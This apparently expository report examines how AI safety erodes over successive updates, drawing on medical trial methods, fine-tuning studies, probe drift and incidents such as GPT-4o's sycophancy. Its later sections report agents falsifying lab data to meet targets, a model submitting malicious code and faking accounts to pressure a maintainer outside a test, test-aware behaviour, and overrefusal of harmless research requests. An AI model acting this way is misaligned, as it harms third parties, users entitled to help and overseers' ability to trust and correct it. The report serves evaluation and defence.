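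An observational study of registered and published trials, *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, found that the choice of margin does not stop treatment effects from getting worse on average. Carelessly run trials add to the risk, because the two treatments look more alike when some participants take the other group's treatment. If only 10 percent do so, the chance of wrongly accepting the worse treatment can rise from 2.5 percent to between 8 and 10 percent, according to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*. In an AI evaluation, a grading program that mislabels answers at random would similarly shrink the measured difference between two versions.

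### Feng, Emerson and Simon's study of medical AI

The closest study to the AI case is *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019). Until 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved only "locked" algorithms, which stay the same after approval. That year it proposed letting a manufacturer agree on an update procedure in advance and then release updates without a new review each time. The FDA had not said what the procedure should be, so the paper compares several candidates.

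They judged diagnostic software on its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it correctly identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. They called a new version an acceptable update to an old one if it met two conditions:

- It was no more than the tolerance worse on either measure.
- It was better on at least one.

The second condition makes this rule stricter than the one in the refusal example, but two acceptable updates can still add up to an unacceptable change. Suppose the tolerance is 5 points and the software starts with 80 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity. The first update lowers sensitivity to 77.5 percent and raises specificity to 81.25 percent. The second raises sensitivity to 78.75 percent and lowers specificity to 78.75 percent. Each update is acceptable when compared with the previous version, but the software is now worse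 than the original on both measures, so making the same change in one update would not have been acceptable. Eight such pairs of updates would lower each measure by 10 points.

Three of the policies compare a new version with different earlier ones. "Reset" compares it with the latest approved version, and "Baseline" compares it with the initial version. Both accept a 5 percent chance of error in each test. The third policy requires the new version to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. Feng and colleagues also included two extreme policies, approving everything and never updating.

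The policy that uses all approved versions also limits how many mistakes it makes over time. If each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving a bad update, a manufacturer that keeps submitting bad updates will eventually get one through. The policy therefore treats the chance of error as an allowance to share among updates. It counts an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version, and it keeps the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window below a limit:

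expected bad approvals in the window ≤ sum of αₜ over the window ≤ α

Here αₜ is the chance of error that the policy allows for update t, and α is the overall limit. In the simulations α was 0.2 and the window covered about 15 periods, so an even split would give each update a little over 1 percent. When a test leaves the window, its share of the allowance becomes available again. Each new version is compared with the oldest approved version first, and testing stops at the first failure. A version must pass every comparison to be approved, so adding comparisons does not make a wrong approval more likely, and the update's allowance does not need to be divided among them.

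A variant of this policy gives the manufacturer a larger allowance after it proves that a version is better than the previous benchmark. This rewards real progress and lets later updates be approved more quickly.

### What the simulations found

The researchers designed the first simulation to cause bio-creep. Over 200 periods, a manufacturer proposed versions that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. New patient data arrived every period, starting with 200 cases and growing by ten each time. The second simulation ran for 100 periods with 200 new cases in each. Quality rose for the first fifteen periods, then alternately fell and rose for ten periods at a time. The tolerance was 5 points in both simulations. The researchers ran each one 50 times, and the table gives average sensitivity in percent. Specificity was within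 half a point of these figures throughout.

| Policy | Gradual decline: at the end | Rise and fall: at the end | Rise and fall: average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with latest approved version | 71.5 | 80.1 | 79.1 |
| Compare with initial version | 77.9 | 74.9 | 76.6 |
| Compare with all approved versions | 77.8 | 79.9 | 78.7 |
| Never update | 78.8 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| Approve everything | no diagnostic value | 71.1 | 76.2 |

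Comparing each update with the latest version led to bio-creep, a gradual decline in performance over successive updates. In the first simulation, about nine updates passed this test, and performance fell by around 7 points on both measures, more than the tolerance for a single update. Under the other two testing policies, it fell by about 1 point.

In the second simulation, comparing each update with the initial version did worst of the policies that tested anything, and only slightly better than approving every update. This policy approved about 42 updates. The software had started at about 70 percent, so once it had improved to around 80, it could decline a long way and still beat the original, and the policy approved the declines as readily as the improvements.

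Comparison with the latest version did best here. One likely reason is that versions in the falling phases were worse on both measures, so they failed the requirement to improve on one. Bio-creep in the first simulation depended on each loss coming with a small gain elsewhere. AI developers may often face the same trade-off, since an update that makes a model slightly less safe usually makes it better at something. If improvement on any measure is enough, the requirement offers little protection.

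The policy that compared each version with all approved ones came close to the best result in both simulations, but it approved good updates more slowly. In a third simulation, where every proposed version was 4 percent better than the one in use, its average sensitivity over the run was 75.3 percent, compared with 77.1 percent for the latest-version policy and 79.0 percent for approving everything. Feng and colleagues also admit that the policy cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that human experts do a thorough analysis every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

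These examples are artificial, and the first was built to produce the problem. They show that each policy can fail and under what conditions, but not how often real updates follow either pattern.

### Raising the baseline

The refusal example has the same problem if nobody raises the baseline when the model improves. Suppose the first few updates increase the refusal rate from 98 percent to 99.5, and later ones reduce it to 97. The model still passes because it is within 1 point of the original, but the share of harmful requests it answers has risen sixfold from its lowest point, from 0.5 percent to 3.

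One fix is to compare each new version with the best one so far, but the best score is partly luck. If a developer tests twenty versions on 1,000 prompts each, and all have a true refusal rate of 98 percent, the highest score will typically be about 98.8 percent. The next version will then look almost a point worse even if it is just as safe. The variant policy avoids most of this problem by replacing the benchmark only after a separate test shows that the new version is better.

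Even then, the developer should keep the original version, because it may be the only one anyone has assessed in full. A version chosen as the benchmark for its refusal rate may also be worse than the original on something else.

Regulators can keep the reference version fixed between full reviews. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* describes how Chinese rules do this for medical AI. A manufacturer that retrains its software on new data compares the result with the last registered version, much as American rules for other medical devices refer back to the last cleared one. Small changes need no new registration, so they don't change the reference. However, a change counts as major only if the difference in performance is statistically significant, and a small test set is less likely to reveal such a difference, for the same reason that 1,000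 prompts are too few to reveal a 0.2-point loss.

### When the population changes

The guarantee in the 2019 study assumes that the patients and the source of data stay the same. Feng and colleagues also tested the policy when these changed. It still worked as long as a bad update stayed bad throughout, but it approved bad updates when the ranking of the versions kept changing, so that an inferior version looked better at certain times. Average sensitivity was then about 69 percent, lower than the 71 percent from never updating.

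For an AI model, the equivalent is a change in the requests people send, including new tricks for getting round its refusals. If refusals fall from 98 percent last year to 96 this year, the model may have become worse or the prompts may have become harder. The developer can tell these apart by running the old version on this year's prompts, if it has kept that version. Drug researchers, however, can't give last decade's patients a new drug. *A victim of its own progress*, a 2026 article on migraine treatment, recommends basing the tolerance at least partly on the original placebo trials.

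A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020), describes a system that adapts its approval policy. The system tries several policies at once and gives more weight to those that have recently worked well. It can also withhold a prediction, for a fixed penalty, which limits the harm when every version is doing badly. In simulations, repeated testing did well when the population was stable and poorly when it shifted after each approval. The adaptive system did about as well as or better than the best single policy in every setting.

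One result from real data counts against worrying too much about updates. Feng used a decade of intensive-care records to simulate a developer who retrained a model every three months to predict deaths in hospital. Of all the policies compared, approving every update untested gave the lowest average error. Feng still considered this policy too risky in practice, but most of the updates were evidently helpful, or at least harmless.

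### When developers reuse the test

Developers often test many versions on the same questions because good test data are expensive. Reusing the questions can also lead to decline, even with a fixed baseline. Developers learn a little about the test from each result, and later versions can become better suited to its quirks without improving in general.

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues, a team that included FDA scientists, simulated an extreme case. They started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse. A developer proposed 50 changes and tested them all on the same 100 cases, learning only whether each one passed. Each version had to beat the original by a set amount that rose with every approval, which avoided the weakness of a fixed baseline. Even so, ordinary testing approved at least one inferior version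 in 75 percent of the runs. On average, the model appeared in testing to have improved by at least 0.02 on a standard accuracy scale, when it had become worse by 0.025.

Procedures that corrected for the number of tests kept the error rate at the intended 10 percent. They can be slow to approve good updates, but less so if they account for how similar successive versions are. In a second simulation with 15 proposed updates, most of them beneficial, the simplest correction approved an average of two and the most efficient approved 5.5.

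## How small updates combine inside an AI system

One update can undo the harm from another, make it worse, or have no visible effect until the developer adds something else. The refusal example was a simplification in which a model lost a fixed fraction of a point with each update, whatever came before it. Researchers have studied these interactions mostly in small open models, which are cheap to retrain many times. For commercial products, the main evidence comes from the developers' own accounts of what went wrong.

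### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

A plant engineer can replace a pump without touching the fire alarms. With shared parameters, even harmless training can weaken a model's refusals.

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues trained copies of eight open chat models on harmless material, producing 138 modified models, and tested each one on 288 harmful requests. In 84 of the 138, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. One model went from answering 24 percent of the harmful requests before the training to 92 percent after it.

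The result depended heavily on the training material. General instructions and coding exercises weakened refusals in 81 of 90 copies, while maths problems and medical exam questions did so in only 3 of 48. Chance also mattered, as copies that differed only in the random settings of the training run typically ended up about 5 points apart, and in one case 26. Cao and colleagues added no safety training, which a careful developer would normally include, so commercial updates probably do less damage.

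They also used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers as it processes text, to see what had changed inside the models. At the end of the request, a probe from the original model could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones in every copy. Just before the answer began, however, the numbers for harmful requests had become more like those for harmless ones, and this shift was largest in the copies that refused least. The information about harm was still there, but it had less influence on the answer. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) likewise argues that harmless training disrupts the mechanism that produces refusals. A developer who tested only whether a model could recognise a dangerous request would therefore miss the decline.

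### Why the effects do not simply add up

If the effects of updates were additive, their order would not matter. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two open models on three harmless tasks (completing computer code, summarizing German news and answering science questions) in all six possible orders. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that one of the models, Llama-3-8B, answered after each update. It answered 5.8 percent before the first update.

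| Order of updates | After first | After second | After third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 30.4 | 30.4 | 43.3 |
| Code, science, summaries | 30.4 | 34.6 | 33.8 |
| Summaries, code, science | 28.7 | 30.4 | 52.1 |
| Summaries, science, code | 28.7 | 38.8 | 24.6 |
| Science, summaries, code | 10.4 | 22.1 | 19.6 |
| Science, code, summaries | 10.4 | 22.1 | 27.9 |

The science update added less than 5 points when it came first, but about 22 when it came after the summary and code updates. The code update added about 25 points when it came first, but removed 14 when it came after the summary and science updates. Each test used only 240 requests, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, but differences this large are unlikely to be.

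When applied separately to the original model, the three updates raised the share of harmful requests it answered by 24.6, 22.9 and 4.6 percentage points. Adding these rises to the original rate predicts a final rate of about 58 percent, but the actual rate was between 20 and 52 percent, depending on the order of the updates. The same method also overestimated the damage to the other model, Mistral-7B, in every order. Even so, all twelve sequences in the experiment left the model less safe than it started.

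In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) found a larger decline with different tasks. They trained a Llama model on medicine, then law, then code. Its combined score for refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias fell from 91.4 to 43.6. Its average score on the three new tasks rose from 38.2 to 62.7, so a developer who tracked only those tasks would have missed the decline.

Remedies do not simply add up either. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried two on Mistral, which answered about 70 percent of harmful requests after three unprotected updates. Mixing examples of good refusals into the training cut this to 1 percent. Training the model to stay close to its original outputs cut it to 47 percent. Using both remedies cut it to 7 percent, a worse result than the first remedy achieved alone. However, adding the second remedy slightly reduced a side effect, the refusal of harmless questions that sounded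 dangerous.

### When data matters only in combination

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that training examples with little effect on their own can change a model's behaviour once the developer adds ordinary, harmless ones. In one experiment, training small models on outdated names for American birds had little effect by itself. When the researchers also included current bird names, the models often answered unrelated questions as if they were living in the nineteenth century, but only under a particular condition. Other experiments produced harmful behaviour in the same way.

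One possible explanation is that the model needs the ordinary examples as a contrast to learn which feature of the unusual examples goes with the unusual behaviour. Whatever the reason, a reviewer who tested and approved each batch of data separately could miss the effect of using them together.

The finding is limited evidence about creep because Clarke and colleagues used small models, designed the data to produce the effect, and mixed it all into one training run. Nobody has yet shown that the effect occurs by accident, or when a developer adds the two kinds of data in separate updates.

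### Filters that depend on one version of a model

Updating a model can also weaken a safeguard that the developer has not changed. Some safeguard filters read only the text of requests and answers. Others, like the probes that Cao and colleagues used, read the model's internal numbers. Probes are fast and need little computing power, but each one is trained to interpret the numbers in a particular version of the model. After an update, the same numbers may mean something slightly different.

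Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this problem in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, using 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic. They recorded each comment's embedding, the list of about 900 to 1,000 numbers a language model uses to represent it. They trained a filter on most of the embeddings, then imitated the drift from model updates by adding increasing amounts of random noise to the rest.

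The researchers scored the filter by how often it ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one. A perfect filter scores 100 percent and random guessing scores 50. Without noise, the filter scored between 85 and 90 percent. A noise setting below 0.01 made little difference, but above 0.02 the score fell to about 50. The filter's average confidence dropped only from 85 to 73 percent, and it made 72 percent of its errors with high confidence. A developer who monitored confidence alone might not notice that the filter had stopped working.

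The threshold is less alarming than it looks because it corresponds to a much larger shift than Sahoo and colleagues describe. They equate a setting of 0.02 with a shift of 2 percent, or about one degree, but their formula adds that much noise separately to each of the embedding's 896 numbers. The total is 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6, which is 60 percent of the embedding's length and turns it by roughly 31 degrees. They also report a collapse when every embedding shifts in the same direction, which is surprising because a uniform shift should hardly change the order in which such a filter ranks comments. The experiment used a single random seed and no real updates, and they list the size of drift in real products as an open question.

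Studies of real updates show a milder problem. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested four kinds of probe on two open models. Compressing a model lowered the probes' ranking scores by 5 points or more in only 2 percent of tests. Further training did so in 43 to 54 percent of tests, depending on the method, and left about 14 percent of the probes too weak to use. Duan tried an adjustment that needed no newly labelled examples on 111 failing probes, and it at least partly repaired all of them.

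A filter can keep a good ranking score and still stop working as intended, because it also needs a cut-off above which it blocks a request. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set the cut-off so that a probe would wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless requests, then changed the underlying model. In 18 comparisons using publicly released models, the false alarm rate at least doubled in ten and at least halved in one. In the worst case it rose from 1 to 15 percent, although the ranking scores barely moved in any of the 18. Resetting the cut-off with stored harmless requests fixed the problem in each of the first nine comparisons.

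Most of these failures made the filter too strict, which is safer than making it too lenient. But users complain about false alarms, and a developer may respond with another small update that loosens the filter. Cao and colleagues found failures in the more dangerous direction. In the models whose refusals had weakened, a probe applied just before the answer typically missed 39 percent of harmful requests at its old cut-off, while a probe applied at the end of the request missed at most 3 percent. The same update can therefore seriously weaken one filter and leave another almost unaffected.

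### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a commercial product involved GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. An update in April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI published the fullest account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after releasing the update.

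OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. To make an update, its engineers often tested many minor adjustments separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated the result. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial on their own and were meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations, and more recent data.

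One of the changes altered OpenAI's reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as correctness and safety. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

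The main signal could lose influence even if nobody changed its weight. In an invented example, it starts with 60 points of weight out of 100. If engineers add three new signals worth 10 points each, its share falls from 60 percent to 46, though no single addition lowers it by more than 6 percentage points. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.

Before release, the combined model did well in offline evaluations (tests on stored questions), and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. It chose the favourable figures over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

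The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, quoted by a user in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later, it explained how several changes had combined.

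OpenAI then promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was an expert's impression. It began adding sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and said it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. It did not list comparison with an older, fixed baseline among these measures.

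The episode partly supports the idea that changes that seem acceptable individually can cause a failure when combined. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and gave no sycophancy measurements for the individual changes, so the new feedback signal may have caused most of the problem by itself. The company did evaluate the combined model before release, but it had no test for sycophancy, so comparing the model with any baseline would not have revealed the problem.

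### When the test changes too

Even a developer who has the right test may soon change it. Many evaluations use another AI model to grade the answers because people would take too long, and developers replace these graders as better ones appear. Suppose a developer switches to a new model and a new grader at the same time. The table shows invented refusal rates, in percent, for each combination of model and grader.

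| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 98 | 99 |
| New model | 97 | 98 |

The new model scores one percentage point lower than the old one when the same grader scores both. The developer would miss this decline because the old model with the old grader and the new model with the new grader both score 98 percent. If each new grader is slightly more lenient than the last, a model can get worse for years while its score stays the same.

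Even good graders can disagree enough to change a result. The two AI judges that Cao and colleagues used agreed on 98.7 percent of answers, so they disagreed on 13 in every 1,000. If all 13 disagreements went in the same direction, switching judges would move the refusal rate by 1.3 points, more than the 1-point tolerance in the earlier example, but if they cancelled out, the rate would stay the same.

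Developers also retire test sets, either because every model now scores close to 100 percent or because the questions have leaked into training data. The replacement is usually harder, so a lower score on it doesn't necessarily mean the model is worse. The test software can also affect results. Cao and colleagues stopped each answer after 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so a model that gives dangerous instructions after a long warning could look safer than it would with a higher limit. Shire and Kim found many more filter failures in their first nine comparisons than in the other nine, but they had also changed the format of the prompts, so they could not attribute the difference to the kind of update.

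Different test set-ups can produce very different scores for what appears to be the same model. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that Mistral-7B answered 52 percent of the harmful requests they took from the HarmBench collection. Guo and colleagues tested a model of the same name on requests from the same collection, and their combined score of 88.7 implies that it refused at least 66 percent, and so answered at most 34 percent. The two studies used different graders and different selections of requests, and perhaps different releases of the model. Anyone who treated the two results as one model's history would see a change of at least 18 points, but would not know how much the model itself had changed.

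There is little direct research on how graders and tests drift over time. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that help to improve themselves. It warns that a higher score may reflect a change in what the test measures, and that this risk is greatest if the system being improved can also revise the criteria. The warning is based on reasoning, and the survey does not estimate how large the effect is.

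### Why creep may be easier to stop in models

Engineers who modify a plant keep most of the old equipment, so the effects of earlier changes remain. An AI developer can instead train a new base model (the general-purpose model that it later turns into an assistant), whose parameters do not contain the damage from earlier updates. Some ordinary updates may also keep a flaw in one version's parameters from passing to the next. OpenAI, for example, describes its updates to GPT-4o as new rounds of training that begin from a base model.

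Developers can also restore an old version exactly if they have kept it. OpenAI replaced the sycophantic model in about a day. Williams could not have returned its Geismar plant to its 1967 design without shutting down the column and removing the new valves. Restoring a model has limits, though, especially if the model runs as an agent that stores memories or writes new procedures for itself. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 600 papers and found little evidence that developers can remove a harmful influence from later versions once it has spread.

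The largest advantage is probably that models are easy to test. A developer can send a model thousands of dangerous requests without hurting anyone, as long as the model cannot act outside the test, whereas nobody can burst a reboiler every month to see whether the relief valve still works. After every update, Guo and colleagues used 200 requests to compare their model's refusal rate with its original rate. Each check took about five minutes, in a training process that lasted nearly eight hours. Researchers can also run experiments that no plant could, such as making the same change repeatedly or trying several changes in every order, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did.

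### Why it may be harder to stop

Models can change quickly. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, while the invented plant made ten changes in eight years. A busy plant may review far more changes, but most affect only one piece of equipment. Each round of training can affect everything the model does.

It can also be hard to find out which change caused a problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that the company made to its coding assistant between 4 March and 16 April 2026:

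- It reduced the default amount of reasoning, to make the assistant respond faster.
- It tried to clear old reasoning from conversations that had been idle for an hour, but a bug kept deleting it on every later turn.
- It added a line to the system prompt asking for shorter answers.

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problem. The prompt line had passed several weeks of testing. Engineers later ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and one test showed a 3 percent drop. Anthropic withdrew the line four days after releasing it, but the reduced reasoning had stayed in place for about five weeks.

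Finally, small changes can carry over from one generation of models to the next, because developers reuse training data and reward signals. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) provides the clearest evidence, describing a habit that spread through several generations. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175 percent more often in ChatGPT's answers, but this did not seem important at the time. The habit became much more noticeable after GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced it to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That signal tended to rate answers higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins.

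Only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's answers used the Nerdy personality, but those answers contained two-thirds of the mentions of goblins. During training, the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers without that personality, even though the reward did not apply to them. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own answers as training data then reinforced the habit. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. By then GPT-5.5 had started training on data that contained many mentions of goblins, and it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did.

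The goblin references were harmless, and such a distinctive word is easy to count, but OpenAI still took months to find the cause. A slight increase in willingness to help with dangerous requests could pass from one model generation to the next in the same way, and users would have less reason to report it.

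## What tests across successive AI models have found

If small losses pass from one version of a model to the next, as the goblin habit did, successive versions should score steadily worse on the same safety test. To show creeping change, a study must compare at least three versions on an unchanged test and find small losses that all go in the same direction. Comparing two versions can show a regression, but not whether it is part of a trend.

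Safety scores can decline steadily across three versions of a model by chance alone. If all three versions are equally safe and their scores differ only by chance, the scores have six equally likely orders, one of which is a steady decline. A researcher who followed twelve such model families would expect about two of them to show what looks like creep.

Most researchers test the releases that companies announce under a new name or number. Outsiders often can't see the smaller updates in between, and some releases start from a new base model, which may not carry over the effects of earlier updates. Published tests are therefore better at showing how releases differ than how updates add up.

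### Comparisons of two versions

The widest comparison, *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025), covers nine product families. It tests models as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using software tools. In each of its 40 workplace scenarios, the agent is under pressure to meet a target and could cheat to do so. In one, a clinical trial needs at least 50 eligible patients, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. The agent can report the shortfall or alter the other 25 patients' lab results.

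Each scenario had two versions, one that ordered the agent to meet the target and one that only mentioned it, so each model had about 80 runs. A panel of AI judges rated every run, and the table shows the percentage in which they thought the agent had deliberately broken a rule.

| Older and newer model | Older (%) | Newer (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 and 4.20 | 40.0 | 62.8 | +22.8 |
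| GPT-5.1 and 5.5 | 6.3 | 21.2 | +14.9 |
| Qwen, small (3 and 3.6) | 39.2 | 43.8 | +4.5 |
| Kimi K2 and K2.6 | 32.5 | 33.8 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 | −1.3 |
| GLM 4.6 and 5.1 | 30.4 | 25.0 | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M2 and M2.7 | 42.5 | 35.9 | −6.6 |
| Qwen, large (3 and 3.6) | 35.4 | 28.8 | −6.7 |
| Gemini Pro 3.0 and 3.1 | 55.6 | 43.8 | −11.8 |

Violations fell in five families and rose in four, but only the rises for Grok and GPT were too large to attribute to chance. The average change was a rise of 1.3 points, mainly because of those two families, while the median change was a fall of 1.3 points. The judges' average severity rating fell in seven of the nine families.

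The test is too small to detect creep. With 80 runs per version and a violation rate of about 30 percent, the difference between two versions has a standard error of roughly 7 percentage points, although using the same scenarios for both may reduce this. Some pairs also skip versions. For example, Opus 4.6 came between the two Opus models in the table, and the results don't show whether it was better or worse than either of them. No human checked the AI judges' scores.

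In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) tested four multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, and later tested their successors. They used 726 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, and human raters judged the results. From each model to its successor, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 19 to 27 percent for GPT and from 9 to 19 percent for Claude. It fell from 62 to 55 percent for Pixtral and from 39 to 34 percent for Qwen.

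The overall rate for GPT combines two kinds of attack whose success rates seem to have moved in opposite directions. Attacks that used an image succeeded 9 percent of the time against GPT-4o and 27 percent against GPT-5. Attacks that used only text may have become slightly less successful, falling from 30 percent to 26 percent, but the paper gives two different rates for GPT-4o: 30 percent in the appendix and about 4 percent in the main text. If the lower figure is right, text-only attacks also became far more successful.

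The raters also changed between phases, from a group of 17 to one of 12, and a stricter second group would make the newer models look worse. Ford and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for differences between raters. Its standard errors are about four times as large for comparisons between phases as for comparisons within the first phase. The Pixtral figures compare a small model with a larger one, so size may explain part of that improvement.

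A behaviour can also disappear in a single step. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), researchers asked models to score the reliability of a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. Claude Opus 4.1 refused all 15 times on its website, and GPT-5.1 Chat refused some of the time. Within one version cycle, the refusals had faded in both families. But this result comes from a single prompt, and Opus 4.1 never refused it through the programming interface, so the way researchers reached the model made as much difference as the version.

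### Series of three or more versions

The largest study of longer series looks at the security of the code that models write. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) followed seven model families through three releases each. Every model wrote 100 programs for each of 119 tasks, and the researchers ran the programs to see whether they worked and whether they withstood an attack. In all seven families, the newest release wrote more programs that passed both tests than the first release.

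They also tracked the gap between the share of programs that worked and the share that both worked and were secure. Suppose 80 percent of a model's programs work and 60 percent are also secure, a gap of 20 points. If its successor scores 95 and 70, it writes more secure programs, but the gap has grown to 25 points and a larger share of its working programs are insecure.

By the newest release, every family had narrowed its gap on at least one measure, but none had closed it. In three families, the gap widened at the middle release, which a comparison of only the first and newest releases would not show. Despite the overall improvement, the newest proprietary models also made memory and integer errors that their predecessors did not make.

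This study extends an earlier one by Cannavale and colleagues, which tested four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama on the same set of tasks. The gap narrowed for GPT and Claude but not for Llama. Neither study found a model family that became steadily less secure.

In the clearest series of minor releases, refusals rose suddenly. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 the same 141 requests for help with protein research, five times each. A third of the requests involved harmless human proteins, and another third involved toxins or the most dangerous pathogens. The first two versions behaved alike, but Opus 4.7 refused 76.6 percent of the harmless requests, up from 32.9 percent.

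Opus 4.7 was more cautious than its predecessors but no better at recognising dangerous requests. Weidener and colleagues scored each model on how well it separated dangerous requests from harmless ones, and Opus 4.7's score was 65 percent lower than its predecessors'. Nearly all the refusals from Anthropic's models came with the same kind of reason, so the researchers suspected the service around the models more than the models' parameters. A change to a safeguard filter could be one such cause.

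Some behaviour hardly changes between generations. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares several generations of Llama on ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups. Unnecessary refusals rose only from 6.6 percent with Llama-2-7B to 8.6 percent with Llama-3.1-8B, while unsafe answers stayed below 0.12 percent. This counts against the idea that safety usually erodes from one generation to the next, but the test is so easy that a model's safety could weaken considerably before the model started to fail it.

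*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) reports tests of seven Claude models on 25 programming prompts, each run by hand three to five times. Some newer models failed formatting tasks that older ones had passed, and one wrapped its answers in unrequested data. Results on tasks involving databases and passwords stayed stable. The researchers saw no steady trend and describe the work as exploratory.

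They also noticed that one database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed a security test the next. They suspected that Anthropic had made an unannounced change, but with so few runs, ordinary variation between answers could explain the result equally well. They also cite a larger case from 2023 that is harder to attribute to chance. Between March and June of that year, the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52 percent to 10 percent, although the model's name stayed the same.

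### The UK institute's attack tests

The most striking improvement between versions comes from tests of advanced models by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safety filters. The model took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI's post *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

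Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack with simulated tools in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. When an agent works for a long time, software condenses its earlier work into a summary so that it can continue. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 attacked in every run. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Of the seven models in the replay, only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked.

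The same team then wrote 100 new simulated exercises and tested eight models on them. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Series | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.8: 8% | 5: 1% | 5.5: 0% |
| Claude Mythos | 5: 60% | 5.1: 0.3% | – |
| GPT | 5.5: 0% | 5.6 Sol: 7% | 6 Astra: 32% |

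The Opus models became safer with each version and the GPT models became more dangerous, though both trends are less certain than they look, for different reasons.

Mythos 5 considered that the exercise might be a test of its behaviour in only 2 percent of its runs, while later Claude models did so far more often. A model that behaves well because it thinks it is being tested may behave differently in ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from this suspicion. Anthropic and AISI disagree on the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The first Opus figure may also be too low, because Opus 4.8 often ran out of room for its working record before an exercise ended.

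The GPT results raise the opposite doubt, that the 32 percent may be too high. In 89 percent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24 percent. A model that believes no real person can get hurt may attack more readily than it would on the open internet, though the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

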